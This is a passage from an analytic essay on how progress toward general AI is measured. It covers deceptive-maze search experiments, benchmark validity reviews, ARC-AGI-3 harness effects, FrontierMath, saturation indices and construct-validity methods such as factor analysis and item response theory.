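*The AI Progress Paradox*, an essay from the GPT-4 period, suggests that first steps are easy to misread because developers discover what a problem involves only by solving its early parts. They can't see how a car handles rubbish blowing across the road until it can stay in its lane, and it won't drive far enough to meet fire crews until it can handle the rubbish. A driverless car run by Cruise entered a construction area and stopped in wet concrete. The essay treated driverless cars as a goal that kept receding, but Waymo's mileage since then shows that such a goal can still be reachable.

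### A maze in which the nearest robots fail

The first-step fallacy concerns how people read a score. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, showed what can happen when a search follows one. They simulated a robot in a maze, steered by a small neural network, and used an evolutionary algorithm to improve the network. The algorithm tries out many networks, selects some of them, makes slightly altered copies and repeats the process. Lehman and Stanley compared three ways of selecting:

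- Nearness to the goal. A network's score was b − d, where d is the straight-line distance from the robot's finishing point to the goal and b is a constant that keeps the score positive.
- Novelty. The score was the average distance from the robot's finishing point to the closest finishing points of other robots, including unusual ones from earlier in the run. The goal played no part in it.
- Chance. Each network received a random score.

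They ran each method 40 times on two mazes:

| Selection method | Medium maze: runs that succeeded | Medium maze: average trials needed | Hard maze: runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 56,334 | 3 of 40 |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 18,274 | 39 of 40 |
| Chance | 21 of 40 | – | 4 of 40 |

In the hard maze, some dead ends lie close to the goal, and a robot on the correct route has to move away from the goal before it can reach it. Selecting robots for their nearness to the goal filled the dead ends and did no better than chance. Lehman and Stanley compare the problem to a Chinese finger trap, which tightens when you pull your fingers apart, so you have to push them together to get free.

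Lehman and Stanley designed these mazes to mislead a search that rewards getting closer to the goal, so the results don't show how often real research problems mislead in the same way. Straight-line distance was also a crude measure. Distance along the open corridors would have led the robots to the goal, but calculating it requires a map of the maze, and nobody has an equivalent map for general intelligence.

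Novelty isn't a dependable substitute either. When Lehman and Stanley removed two walls from the hard maze, robots could wander off into empty space and keep finishing somewhere new. Rewarding novelty then succeeded in 5 of 100 runs, and rewarding nearness to the goal succeeded in 2. Even in the closed maze, the search for novelty relied on a final test of whether each robot had finished within five units of the goal. Without that test the researchers would not have known when to stop, and there is no such test for general intelligence.

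The maze gives evaluators a reason not to dismiss a design just because it scores below its rivals. The design may be on the longer route that works or may simply be worse, and an evaluator can't tell which from the score.

### Large models as a counterexample

Goertzel and Wigmore wrote before large language models arrived. Developers first train these models to predict text and then refine them for many uses, instead of building them for one test. In the comparison by Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5 outscored GPT-4 in seven of the ten domains and equalled it in the other three. According to the 2011 illustration, GPT-5's zero for memory storage should have left it badly impaired, but it got full marks in two domains.

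Results on paid work also count against the third step. Nobody had a set of simple special-purpose programs that could do GDPval's tasks better than the best general model.

In an exchange below the 2011 essay, a reader proposed the Hutter Prize, a contest to compress text into as few bits as possible, as a measure of progress that would be hard to game. Goertzel replied that small gains would come from adjusting existing compressors, that very large gains would need something like a human mind, and that there might be nothing feasible in between. Compressing text and predicting it are mathematically the same problem, because a program needs fewer bits to store a word it rated as likely. Language models turned out to be something in between. They predict text far better than the compressors of 2011 did, and they can write, translate and program, though they are not complete minds.

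The claim that a simple program will beat an unfinished general system on any test is therefore wrong, at least if large models count as unfinished general systems. Someone could object that a large model might be a less obvious version of what Adams and colleagues warned about as a "big switch statement", a collection of narrow programs with a switch that picks the right one for each task. In a large model, the narrow programs would be thousands of skills learned from text.

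*The AI Progress Paradox* makes a similar objection to GPT-4's exam results. The tasks models were passing at the time were all self-contained, and a qualified person could have done each part in a few minutes. The essay compares this to a tennis player winning all four major tournaments, which is impressive but doesn't suggest the player will soon win the Tour de France. The objection was fair for exams, but it is weaker for GDPval's tasks, which were also self-contained but much longer.

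Hendrycks and colleagues warn that companies sometimes train models on questions very similar to those in a benchmark, so some of the improvement across many tests may come from preparing for them. But such preparation is a poor explanation for a model's useful work on documents that a professional wrote for the occasion.

The 2011 argument probably fits some ways of building AI better than others. A team that designs components one at a time, as OpenCog's did, may have little to show until most of them are in place. Training a large model adjusts its internal numbers together, so many abilities can improve in the same run. Goertzel accepted in the discussion that a team can measure progress if it already trusts its own approach. He thought the hard part was finding a measure based only on what a system accomplishes, with no assumptions about how it works.

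### A missing component that no test covers

The success of large models does not refute the weaker claim that a system may lack something essential that no current test reveals.

Tests can miss a system's lack of long-term memory. Most benchmarks give a system everything it needs at the start of a task and finish in one session, so a system that forgets everything afterwards loses no marks. Pasting in long documents also hides the gap, but Hendrycks and colleagues expect this workaround to fail on jobs that require weeks of accumulated experience. Search tools make up for a model's unreliable recall of facts, which hides that weakness and makes it harder to notice that the model has no lasting record of its own experiences.

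Memory was at least on the list of things to test. In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues launched a contest with $200,000 in prizes for tests to fill the largest gaps they had found, which affect five of the ten faculties they list. A serious weakness in any of those five could easily have gone unnoticed. General intelligence may also need abilities that nobody has listed, and the contest offers no prizes for testing those.

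This limits a more hopeful proposal from Adams and colleagues, including Goertzel. They would regard good results in 25% of the areas of human competence as interesting progress, 50% as very substantial progress and 90% as almost there. That scale is reasonable if the last 10% of areas resemble the rest. But they also repeat a warning from John Laird and Robert Wray that a design which meets some of the requirements for general intelligence may be impossible to extend to the others, so a system at 90% could be nearly finished or unable to go any further.

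### Telling the two pictures apart

General ability might build up gradually and show in good tests, or little of it might appear until a system's components are nearly complete. Goertzel suggested a test that could distinguish these possibilities. Evaluators would assemble a wide variety of tasks, keep them secret from every developer, and measure how well each system learned to do them. He predicted that most systems would do very poorly until they reached a critical level of completeness, when their scores would jump and then improve steadily. If ability builds up gradually instead, scores should climb from one generation of models to the next without a long flat stretch at the start.

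Comparing GPT-4 with GPT-5 can't settle this, because two points don't show the shape of a curve and the task descriptions are public. Evaluators would need to use the same task source, harness and scoring rule across several generations of models.

They would also have to rule out a jump caused by the scoring method. If one mistake spoils a ten-step job and errors are independent, raising the reliability of each step from 90% to 99% lifts the success rate from 35% to 90%. Steady improvement on the steps can therefore look like a breakthrough on the whole job. Scoring the individual steps as well would show whether this had happened. If the step scores also jumped, that would be better evidence for Goertzel's prediction.

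Evaluators could also change one component of an AI system and see which scores change. Neuropsychologists learn what a part of the brain does by studying people who have lost it, and Goertzel pointed out that researchers can adjust an AI system and observe the effects much more easily. They could, for example, give a model lasting memory, leave everything else unchanged and repeat all the tests. If components add up, scores on memory tasks should rise and the others should barely move. If they multiply, planning and reasoning should improve as well. Fourati has used his formula to calculate how much GPT-5's total would rise with better memory storage, but he held the other nine scores fixed, so the result can't show whether better memory would improve them.

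## Choosing tasks and running the test

To design a sound test, evaluators have to decide what they are measuring, which tasks to sample, which people to compare the machine with, and how much of the test to publish. Then they have to choose a harness and a scoring rule, and work out how large a difference in scores must be to be meaningful. Any of these choices can change the result, even if the AI system stays the same.

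### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, checked how carefully researchers make these choices. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, then searched the titles and abstracts for words about benchmarks and language models, which left 2,189 papers. A language model screened out most of these. 29 experts read the remaining 522 and kept 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

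| What the benchmark's creators did | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defined the skill they were measuring | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared the models with people | 32.4% |
| Chose at least some tasks at random | 17.1% |
| Reported uncertainty or ran a statistical test | 16.0% |

The 53.4% is generous, because it includes papers that only argued that their design was realistic. The reviewers also had to use their judgement, and when two of them assessed the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out tests that companies release without submitting them to a conference. But these limitations are too small to explain the gap between 16% and good practice.

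Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark creators define the skill they want to test, keep other skills from affecting the score, sample representative tasks, disclose what they reused, prepare for leaks, compare models statistically, study the errors, and justify the claim that the test measures the skill.

### Defining the skill and sampling the tasks

Without a definition, evaluators can't tell which causes of failure should count. GSM8K, a popular set of school maths word problems, requires reading, reasoning and arithmetic. Its creators were interested in reasoning, so they gave their own model a calculator. Bean and colleagues would build the calculator into the benchmark, because otherwise a model that reasons well but multiplies badly can lose marks in one laboratory and not in another. They consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school maths but are more doubtful about using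 its scores to measure logical reasoning.

The next mistake is to use whatever tasks are easy to get, which statisticians call convenience sampling. In the review, 12.3% of benchmarks relied on it entirely and another 27.0% in part, although a later passage gives 27.0% as the total. Bean and colleagues give the example of the AIME, an American mathematics contest that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score doesn't predict how well it will handle larger numbers. An evaluator can expose this weakness by changing the numbers and running the test again.

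Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that no finite set of tasks can represent general ability, however carefully someone samples it. Their title comes from a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the world. The museum has rooms for particular kinds of things, such as carrots, and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

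They found the same kind of arrangement in two influential benchmarks. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that one of its creators described as an attempt to map the whole world of objects. Its categories came from a database of English words that linguists had built for another purpose. About 45% of the pictures came from the United States and 1% from China. GLUE is a test of general language understanding. Its creators informally asked colleagues for task ideas, received 30, and dropped those with licensing problems, awkward formats or too little room for improvement. These reasons are sensible, but they don't make the remaining tasks representative of language understanding. Even so, when a Microsoft model beat the human score on GLUE's successor in 2021, the company called it a milestone toward general AI.

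Raji and colleagues object to the claim that benchmarks measure general ability, and they don't think adding more tasks would help. They do say that benchmarks are useful for specific, well-defined tasks.

If a system can't do one ordinary thing that the definition requires, it isn't general, so even a limited test can rule out generality. Passing the test is much weaker evidence that a system is general, because it may fail at something the test omits. But when scores rise on many kinds of task that developers didn't prepare for, the most natural explanation is that the systems have become more broadly capable.

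### ARC-AGI and the people it tested

The ARC-AGI tests, which follow Chollet's definition, use one kind of puzzle instead of trying to cover every kind of task. Chollet built the first version in 2019 to expose systems that had stored many skills but couldn't work out a new rule. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, began to solve these puzzles in late 2024. A second version followed in 2025 with puzzles that combine several rules, and newer reasoning models went on to solve those too.

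The third version, ARC-AGI-3, uses turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, discover the goal, learn how the game responds and plan how to win. The first results were close to zero. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, which runs the tests, gives scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. Within months, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored close to the maximum.

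Scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend on how many actions a system needs compared with people, so the choice of people matters. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, about 500 members of the public, who weren't selected for skill at puzzles, played the games. ARC Prize paid them $115 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they completed. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it.

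That baseline leaves out everyone who got stuck, so it describes a typical successful player rather than a typical person. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's own logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. Treating 100% as the ordinary human level would therefore set the bar at about twice the average tester's score.

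Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels. The human players had no financial reason to limit their actions, since the bonus was for finishing. But the models weren't told that extra actions would lower their score either, so the comparison doesn't obviously favour them.

### Keeping the items secret

ARC Prize lets anyone play 25 demonstration games but ranks models on different ones, because developers can train on any game they have seen. FrontierMath, a set of very hard, original mathematics problems from Epoch AI, is also mostly private, but OpenAI paid for it and has access to many of the problems.

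Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares the model's scores on two groups of problems in Tier 4, the hardest part of the set. OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 problems, along with their solutions. Its model solved 25% of those 28 and 55% of the 20 that Epoch had held back. If OpenAI had trained on the problems it could see, the model should have scored higher on those. Epoch found that the gap was not statistically significant, so it isn't good evidence that the held-back problems were easier.

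Secrecy prevents outsiders from checking the answers. Epoch AI had mathematicians review every problem, and it reports that a second review of a random sample found errors in about 1 in 20. Yet Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7. Until such errors were fixed, correct answers could have been marked wrong.

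Publishing a test's questions lets outsiders check them. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 specialist academic questions, is public. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 99 of the exam's physics questions, found 16 whose official answer was incorrect or physically impossible, and reported them to the organisers. An evaluator therefore has to choose between the risk that developers have seen the questions and the risk that mistakes go unnoticed because outsiders can't check them.

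### One model, two harnesses

Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 come from the same private games. The main difference is what the software let the model remember.

Before each move, a reasoning model reasons through the situation in text that its developer keeps hidden. ARC Prize's standard harness doesn't carry that text over to the next move, so the model keeps only the visible notes it wrote. The other harness, the "provider adapter", keeps the hidden reasoning. It also uses compaction, summarising the record of a game when it grows too long so that the model can continue.

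OpenAI had investigated the problem in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In the harness ARC Prize used then, the model lost its reasoning after every action and had to work out the game again. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, it also began to lose its oldest moves. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI had an interest in finding a higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra then showed an even larger effect.

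The two famous scores also come from different settings for reasoning effort, which controls how much a model thinks before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At maximum effort, scores in the two harnesses differ by 36 points. Effort makes a large difference in the standard harness but hardly any with the adapter. Astra can play these games with almost no thinking if it keeps track of where it is, but someone who saw only the standard harness results would conclude that it needs a lot.

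ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result. It uses the standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, and it believes a future AGI should be able to win under them. That is a reasonable requirement for a system described as general. But these conditions don't affect every model equally, because OpenAI trains its models to rely on reasoning that the harness discards.

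A customer who wants to know what Astra can do as a product should look at the adapter scores. These scores are also better for comparing Astra with people, because the human players remembered their thinking from one move to the next, and ARC Prize has no baseline for people who had to start each move from their notes.

In a third set-up, Astra could write and run its own code. It built maps, simulators and planning programs for individual games. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human players had no such help.

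None of these scores shows that Astra has reached the end state, and ARC Prize doesn't claim that it has. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most situations outside a game.

### Marking one answer or demanding every answer

In Bean and colleagues' review, 81.3% of benchmarks relied at least partly on exact matching, in which a program compares the model's answer with an official one. This takes little work and doesn't depend on a marker's judgment, but it gives full marks for a lucky guess. It also doesn't show whether the model would get the same question right if asked again.

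Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, made consistency part of the score. Their benchmark, from Google, has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. Kelly and colleagues ran 18 models several times and marked the same answers in different ways:

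- On a single try, the five best models got 96% to 98% of questions right.
- When a model had several tries at a family and needed to succeed only once, those five scored 100%.
- When it had to be right on every try and every variant, they averaged 85.8%, and the best of them reached 92.4%.

Some of this drop follows from simple arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will answer four questions four times each without a mistake only 61% of the time. The best models did much better, which suggests that their errors cluster on particular questions. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across the benchmark.

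The best rule depends on the use. A mathematician looking for a proof can try a hundred times and keep the one that works, if a computer can check it. A company that processes invoices without supervision needs the strict rule, because nobody will be there to pick the correct attempt.

Kelly and colleagues began with failures that people had shared on social media, then wrote new questions of the same kinds. They kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. The question also had to be simple and relatable, and it had to be shocking to see a leading model fail it. Because the benchmark was built from weak spots, the 85.8% figure does not estimate how reliable these models are on easy questions in general.

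Humanity's Last Exam also selected questions that AI failed, but these were specialist questions rather than simple tasks. Neuroscience News' *Humanity’s Last Exam* reports that the exam's organisers removed any question an AI could answer during development. The low early scores were therefore partly a result of the selection, and models had a lot of room to improve as they learned more specialist material. A model could improve rapidly on that exam without getting any better at counting mugs, so researchers who followed only one of the two tests would get a different idea of what was improving from those who followed only the other, even though both sets of scores were accurate.

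### Uncertainty and saturation

Even with good questions and a fair harness, a score is only an estimate. If a model gets a fraction p of n questions right, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the 95% margin is about twice that. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% on Tier 4's 48 private problems, which gives a margin of about 14 points either way. Halving the margin would take four times as many problems, and few mathematicians can write problems this hard.

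That formula covers the luck of which questions are on the test, but luck also affects each run. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of an earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, in different harnesses. The model solved six problems each time, but not all the same six. Counting every problem it solved at least once gives eight, or 17% instead of 13%.

Models also quickly approach the maximum score on small tests. The best model scored about 5% on Tier 4 when Epoch launched it in July 2025. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, an article by henry (2026) in the Chinese outlet QbitAI, reports that Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and solved the last problem that no AI had solved. The corrected version has 41 private problems, so Astra missed one. The next model can beat it by at most one problem, which would be almost no evidence of which is better at mathematics.

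The rise from 5% to 97.6% is real, but it spans two versions of the test. Digital Applied (2026) reports that scores rose for all models after Epoch's corrections, while their ranking stayed similar. Part of the apparent progress in mid-2026 therefore came from correcting the answer key.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied saturation in 60 language benchmarks. They asked whether the gap between the best model and the fifth best was larger than chance could explain. With s₁ and s₅ as those two scores, their index is:

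S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

R is the gap divided by its estimated uncertainty. If the five models are almost tied, R is near 0 and S is near 1. Akhtar and colleagues count an S of 0.7 or more as high saturation, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks reached it.

That count depends heavily on how uncertainty is calculated. The usual formula divides by n, the number of questions, but Akhtar and colleagues divide by √n so that a few enormous benchmarks don't dominate. On a test of 400 questions where the best model scores 90% and the fifth 86%, their formula gives a high saturation score of 0.86, while dividing by n gives only 0.05. When they recalculated their own data by dividing by n, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category out of five, although the order from most to least saturated hardly changed. The order is therefore more trustworthy than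 the figure of 29.

They also found that larger tests were less saturated. This is partly built into the formula, since more questions make the same gap count for more, but using more questions is still good advice for anyone designing a test. Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated, though that trend alone was not statistically significant. Keeping the questions private made no detectable difference, but only four of the benchmarks were private, so the study could easily have missed a benefit.

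The index can also be high when every model does badly. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation and distinguish it from saturation near the ceiling. The first models on ARC-AGI-3 all scored below 1%, so the test could hardly separate them. It became informative when better models arrived, and stopped being informative when Astra reached the top.

Once a benchmark is saturated, its creators usually write a harder one. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) chose 68 questions that no mathematician had answered, most of them posed by Paul Erdős. A model has $300 and up to 72 hours to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Astra, which had nearly saturated another mathematics test, scored 3%, and four other models scored 0%. The test can underestimate mathematical ability, because a model may find a correct argument but fail to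 write it in Lean within the budget.

Harder tests are becoming more difficult to build. An entry from May 2026 in Epoch AI's *AI in math* advises designers of new reasoning tests to give up at least one of four conveniences: text-only questions, short tasks, easy grading, and human experts who can outperform the models. FrontierMath Erdős has text-only questions and automatic grading, but it takes much longer to run, and no expert knows the answers.

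## Checking whether the tests measure what they name

A benchmark can have correct answers, plenty of questions and a fair harness, and still measure something other than the ability in its title. For example, a reasoning test might mostly measure how many facts a model has stored. Reasoning is a construct, meaning that it can't be observed directly, so evaluators check whether a test measures it by comparing the test's scores with scores on other tests.

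### A network of expected relations

Psychologists developed this method in the 1950s, when a committee of the American Psychological Association was deciding what a publisher should find out about a test before releasing it. Some tests were easy to check against an outcome, such as whether would-be pilots passed flight training. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) dealt with constructs for which no single outcome can serve as the standard.

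They proposed writing down how the construct should relate to other things, then checking whether the scores show those relations. The full set of expected relations is called a nomological network. Trochim's *The Nomological Network* traces the term to the Greek for "lawful".

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, applies the idea to language models. He starts from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the same map of human abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues used. In that theory, reasoning covers narrower tasks such as continuing a number sequence or working through a syllogism. People who reason well should also tend to have good working memory, while their emotional intelligence should be neither better nor worse than other people's. To validate a reasoning benchmark, an evaluator would take four steps:

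1. Write down the network before writing any questions.
2. Build a test for each narrow task, and check that it agrees with tests of the same task that other people have built.
3. Combine the task scores into a reasoning score, and see whether it correlates across many models with working memory but not with emotional intelligence.
4. If the results don't match the network, decide whether to change the tests or the theory.

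The fourth step is the hardest, because a mismatch could mean that either the test or the theory is wrong. Freiesleben would usually suspect the test first, since AI researchers have only recently begun to validate their benchmarks. But the theory describes people, and reasoning and working memory may be less closely connected in machines. If they are, an evaluator who keeps adjusting the tests until they correlate will hide that fact.

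His example of a conflict with the theory is a model that scores very high on reasoning and very low on working memory. But one model can't settle the matter, because the network's predictions are about a whole group of models. Similarly, height and weight correlate in people even though some tall people are light.

Psychologists themselves often skip this work. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are.

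### Whether a network is enough

Researchers still disagree about what makes a test valid. The psychologist Denny Borsboom defends a causal account, in which a reasoning test is valid only if reasoning is a real property of the test taker and differences in that property cause the differences in scores. A thermometer meets this standard because heat makes the liquid expand. Freiesleben doubts that anyone can show the same for reasoning in a language model. Researchers who study the inner workings of models have found mechanisms for narrow tasks, such as adding numbers, but nothing comparable for reasoning as a whole.

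Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, who worked on educational testing, developed an inferential account, in which evidence must justify a particular interpretation or use of the score. The same result might justify using a model to check homework but not to draft contracts. The account suits an employer with a specific job in mind. Freiesleben objects that it gives little help in working out what reasoning is, and points out that Kane himself thought abstract constructs usually need a nomological network.

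Freiesleben therefore prefers the nomological account, in which "reasoning" gets its meaning from its relations to other abilities, with no claim about what exists inside the model. Borsboom objects that correlations are never enough, whatever their size. Freiesleben replies that a real cause would produce correlations, so a test without the expected ones has failed on either account. He also expects AI researchers to build richer networks of these relations than psychologists can, because giving hundreds of tests to one model is much easier than giving them to one person.

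His reply works better for rejecting a test than for confirming one. A network of correlations may be enough for evaluators who only want to predict scores on similar tests. But someone who expects an ability to carry over to situations that no test has covered needs some reason to think the same cause will operate there, and correlations alone don't provide one.

### Separating an ability from a format

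Trochim notes in *The Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* that the network came without a practical procedure. Campbell and Fiske (1959) supplied one in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. A researcher measures at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and arranges all the correlations in a grid.

Suppose an evaluator tests reasoning and knowledge, using multiple-choice questions and written answers for each. The invented figures below show two ways the grid could turn out:

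| Pair of tests | Scores follow the ability | Scores follow the format |
|---|---|---|
| Same test, taken twice | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Same ability, different formats | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| Different abilities, same format | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Different abilities, different formats | 0.30 | 0.30 |

In the first case, scores on the two reasoning tests correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on the knowledge tests, despite the different formats, so the tests' names are justified. In the second, scores on the multiple-choice tests correlate with each other whatever the tests are supposed to measure. An evaluator who used only multiple-choice questions would have found a correlation of 0.80 between reasoning and knowledge, and might have concluded that they were nearly the same ability.

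### Factor analysis and the calendar

Twelve benchmarks make 66 pairs, which is too many to judge by eye. Factor analysis looks for a small number of hidden dimensions, called factors, that could have produced all the correlations. With one factor, the model for each test is the formula that Sühr and colleagues used for a single test item, without the baseline:

x = λf + e

Here x is a system's score on the whole test, f is the system's position on the factor, λ is again the loading, and e is everything specific to that test, including luck. If all the scores have the same spread, the predicted correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 give a predicted correlation of 0.72. The square of a test's loading is the share of the variation in its scores that the factor accounts for, which is 64% for a loading of 0.8.

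Because the calculation doesn't identify the factor, a researcher has to decide what to call it by looking at which tests have high loadings, and that interpretation can be wrong.

Suppose newer models do better at both coding and poetry, so that each test correlates 0.8 with release date, but the two tests have nothing else in common. Write d for release date, and u and v for whatever is specific to each test, all unrelated and with a standard deviation of 1:

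coding = 0.8d + 0.6u

poetry = 0.8d + 0.6v

The correlation between the tests is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, because only the d terms are related. Factor analysis of several such tests would find a strong general factor that reflects only the date.

An evaluator can check for this by calculating the correlation that remains among models of the same age:

(r − 0.8 × 0.8) / (1 − 0.8²)

The two tests correlate at 0.64, and controlling for release date reduces that correlation to zero. If they had correlated at 0.79, about 0.42 would remain, and release date would explain only part of their agreement.

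### Ability and difficulty, question by question

Factor analysis usually starts from total scores. Item response theory uses the individual answers, and estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each question together. In the one-parameter version, the chance of a correct answer is:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

θ is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty, on the same scale. When they are equal, the chance is 50%. It rises to 73% if ability is one unit higher than difficulty and 88% if it is two units higher, and falls to 27% if it is one unit lower. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, also describes a three-parameter version. It allows for lucky guesses and for questions that separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than others do.

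The formula can test whether two benchmarks measure the same thing. If they do, one value of θ for each model should predict its answers on both about as well as two separate values would. Indices that summarise a model's capability in one number assume that a single θ is enough.

### What 56 benchmarks measured

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) used both approaches on 56 benchmarks and 53 models. They grouped 17 of the benchmarks under four capabilities (reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarisation) and the other 39 under seven safety concepts, such as bias and refusal of harmful requests. Nobody had designed these benchmarks to fill a grid, so the researchers checked whether benchmarks with the same label ranked the models more alike, on average, than benchmarks with different labels did.

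They first removed eight benchmarks whose rankings looked unreliable. On one of these, bAbI, the instructions called for a single word, but 52 questions had two-word answers such as "west north", and 47 of the 53 models scored zero on all 52.

Among the remaining capability benchmarks, except for summarisation, the names made almost no difference to how closely the results agreed. A reasoning test agreed with a knowledge test about as closely as with another reasoning test. The same pattern appeared in the individual answers. Giving each model a separate ability for each benchmark in a pair, instead of one shared ability, improved predictions by an average of 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks and 0.011 for a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

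The testing conditions may have blurred the difference. Desai and colleagues told models to answer multiple-choice questions with just a letter and limited the answer to five tokens (words or pieces of words), so most models couldn't write out any reasoning first. The models also ranged from half a billion to 685 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), so the largest are likely to outscore the smallest on nearly any test.

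Safety benchmarks had the opposite problem. Those that shared a label for refusal, bias or safety detection often ranked models quite differently, and some pairs ranked them in roughly opposite orders. The tests may still be sound, because a concept such as bias may cover several unrelated things. Desai and colleagues compare this to the Apgar score for newborns, which adds up five signs that need not be correlated. Hendrycks and colleagues' total score for AGI can work the same way.

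Scores on two kinds of safety test were related in the way the tests' designers intended. Refusal tests reward a model for declining dangerous requests, while over-refusal tests penalise it for declining harmless ones, so a model that refused everything would do perfectly on the first kind and fail the second. Scores on the two had an average correlation of −0.42.

BBQ, a test of social bias, was the clearest case of a misleading name. One question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model may choose John, but so may a model that is bad at reasoning. Models' rankings by BBQ accuracy were closer to their rankings on the reasoning tests than to those on the other bias tests. BBQ was also the only bias benchmark in this collection that OpenAI reported when it released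 GPT-5, and a better score there could have come from better reasoning with no change in bias.

Knowledge can affect a fairness score too. DecodingTrust-Fair gives a model facts about a person, including race and sex, asks whether that person earns more than $50,000 a year, and penalises differences between groups. A model that has learned more about real income inequality may make more unequal predictions and score worse. This would explain why the results track knowledge tests more closely than other bias tests.

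Benchmark design had a large effect as well. BBQ's race questions and gender questions ranked models much more similarly than two different gender benchmarks did. In a separate comparison of reasoning, comprehension and refusal tests, sharing a scoring format predicted agreement between tests about twice as strongly as sharing a concept did. When the researchers grouped the scoring formats into only two kinds, scored by another language model or not, the effect of sharing a concept disappeared.

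That last result is less striking than it sounds because, in this comparison, the tests that used a language model as the judge were all refusal tests, so format and concept largely overlapped. The simpler split also grouped reasoning with comprehension, and their rankings were already hard to tell apart. The bias result is better evidence because the researchers could keep the design fixed while changing the subject.

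Desai and colleagues split the models at October 2024, analysed each half separately, and found all the main patterns in both. Only one check, on an over-refusal test, became statistically uncertain in the smaller groups. Format's lead over concept was larger among the newer models, so old and weak systems weren't responsible for it.

### Adjusting for model size

Kearns studied how much of the agreement between tests comes from model size. He used results for 4,395 publicly available models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, including detecting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. He then predicted each model's scores from its number of parameters and correlated the differences between actual and predicted scores. The average correlation fell to 0.48, so models that did better than predicted on one task still tended to do so on others.

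In an ordinary factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared. Model size accounted for about 47% of the differences between models on that factor (R² = 0.474). Kearns concluded that the factor was largely a stand-in for size, and built a statistical model that treats size as an influence on ability. No single factor dominates in that analysis, where the three largest account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance.

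But a version that left size out gave almost the same split, at 41%, 37% and 14%. Both versions allowed for lucky guesses and for the S-shaped rise of scores with ability. That change, much more than adding size, seems to have broken up the dominant factor. The three factors in Kearns's preferred model still correlate with size, with R² values between 0.38 and 0.55.

Thousands of models may also provide much less independent evidence than their number suggests, because near-copies tend to succeed and fail together on every task. Kearns reports that David Ilić and Gilles Gignac kept only 591 of an earlier set of 3,862 models from the same leaderboard after removing redundant ones.

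### Adjusting for release date

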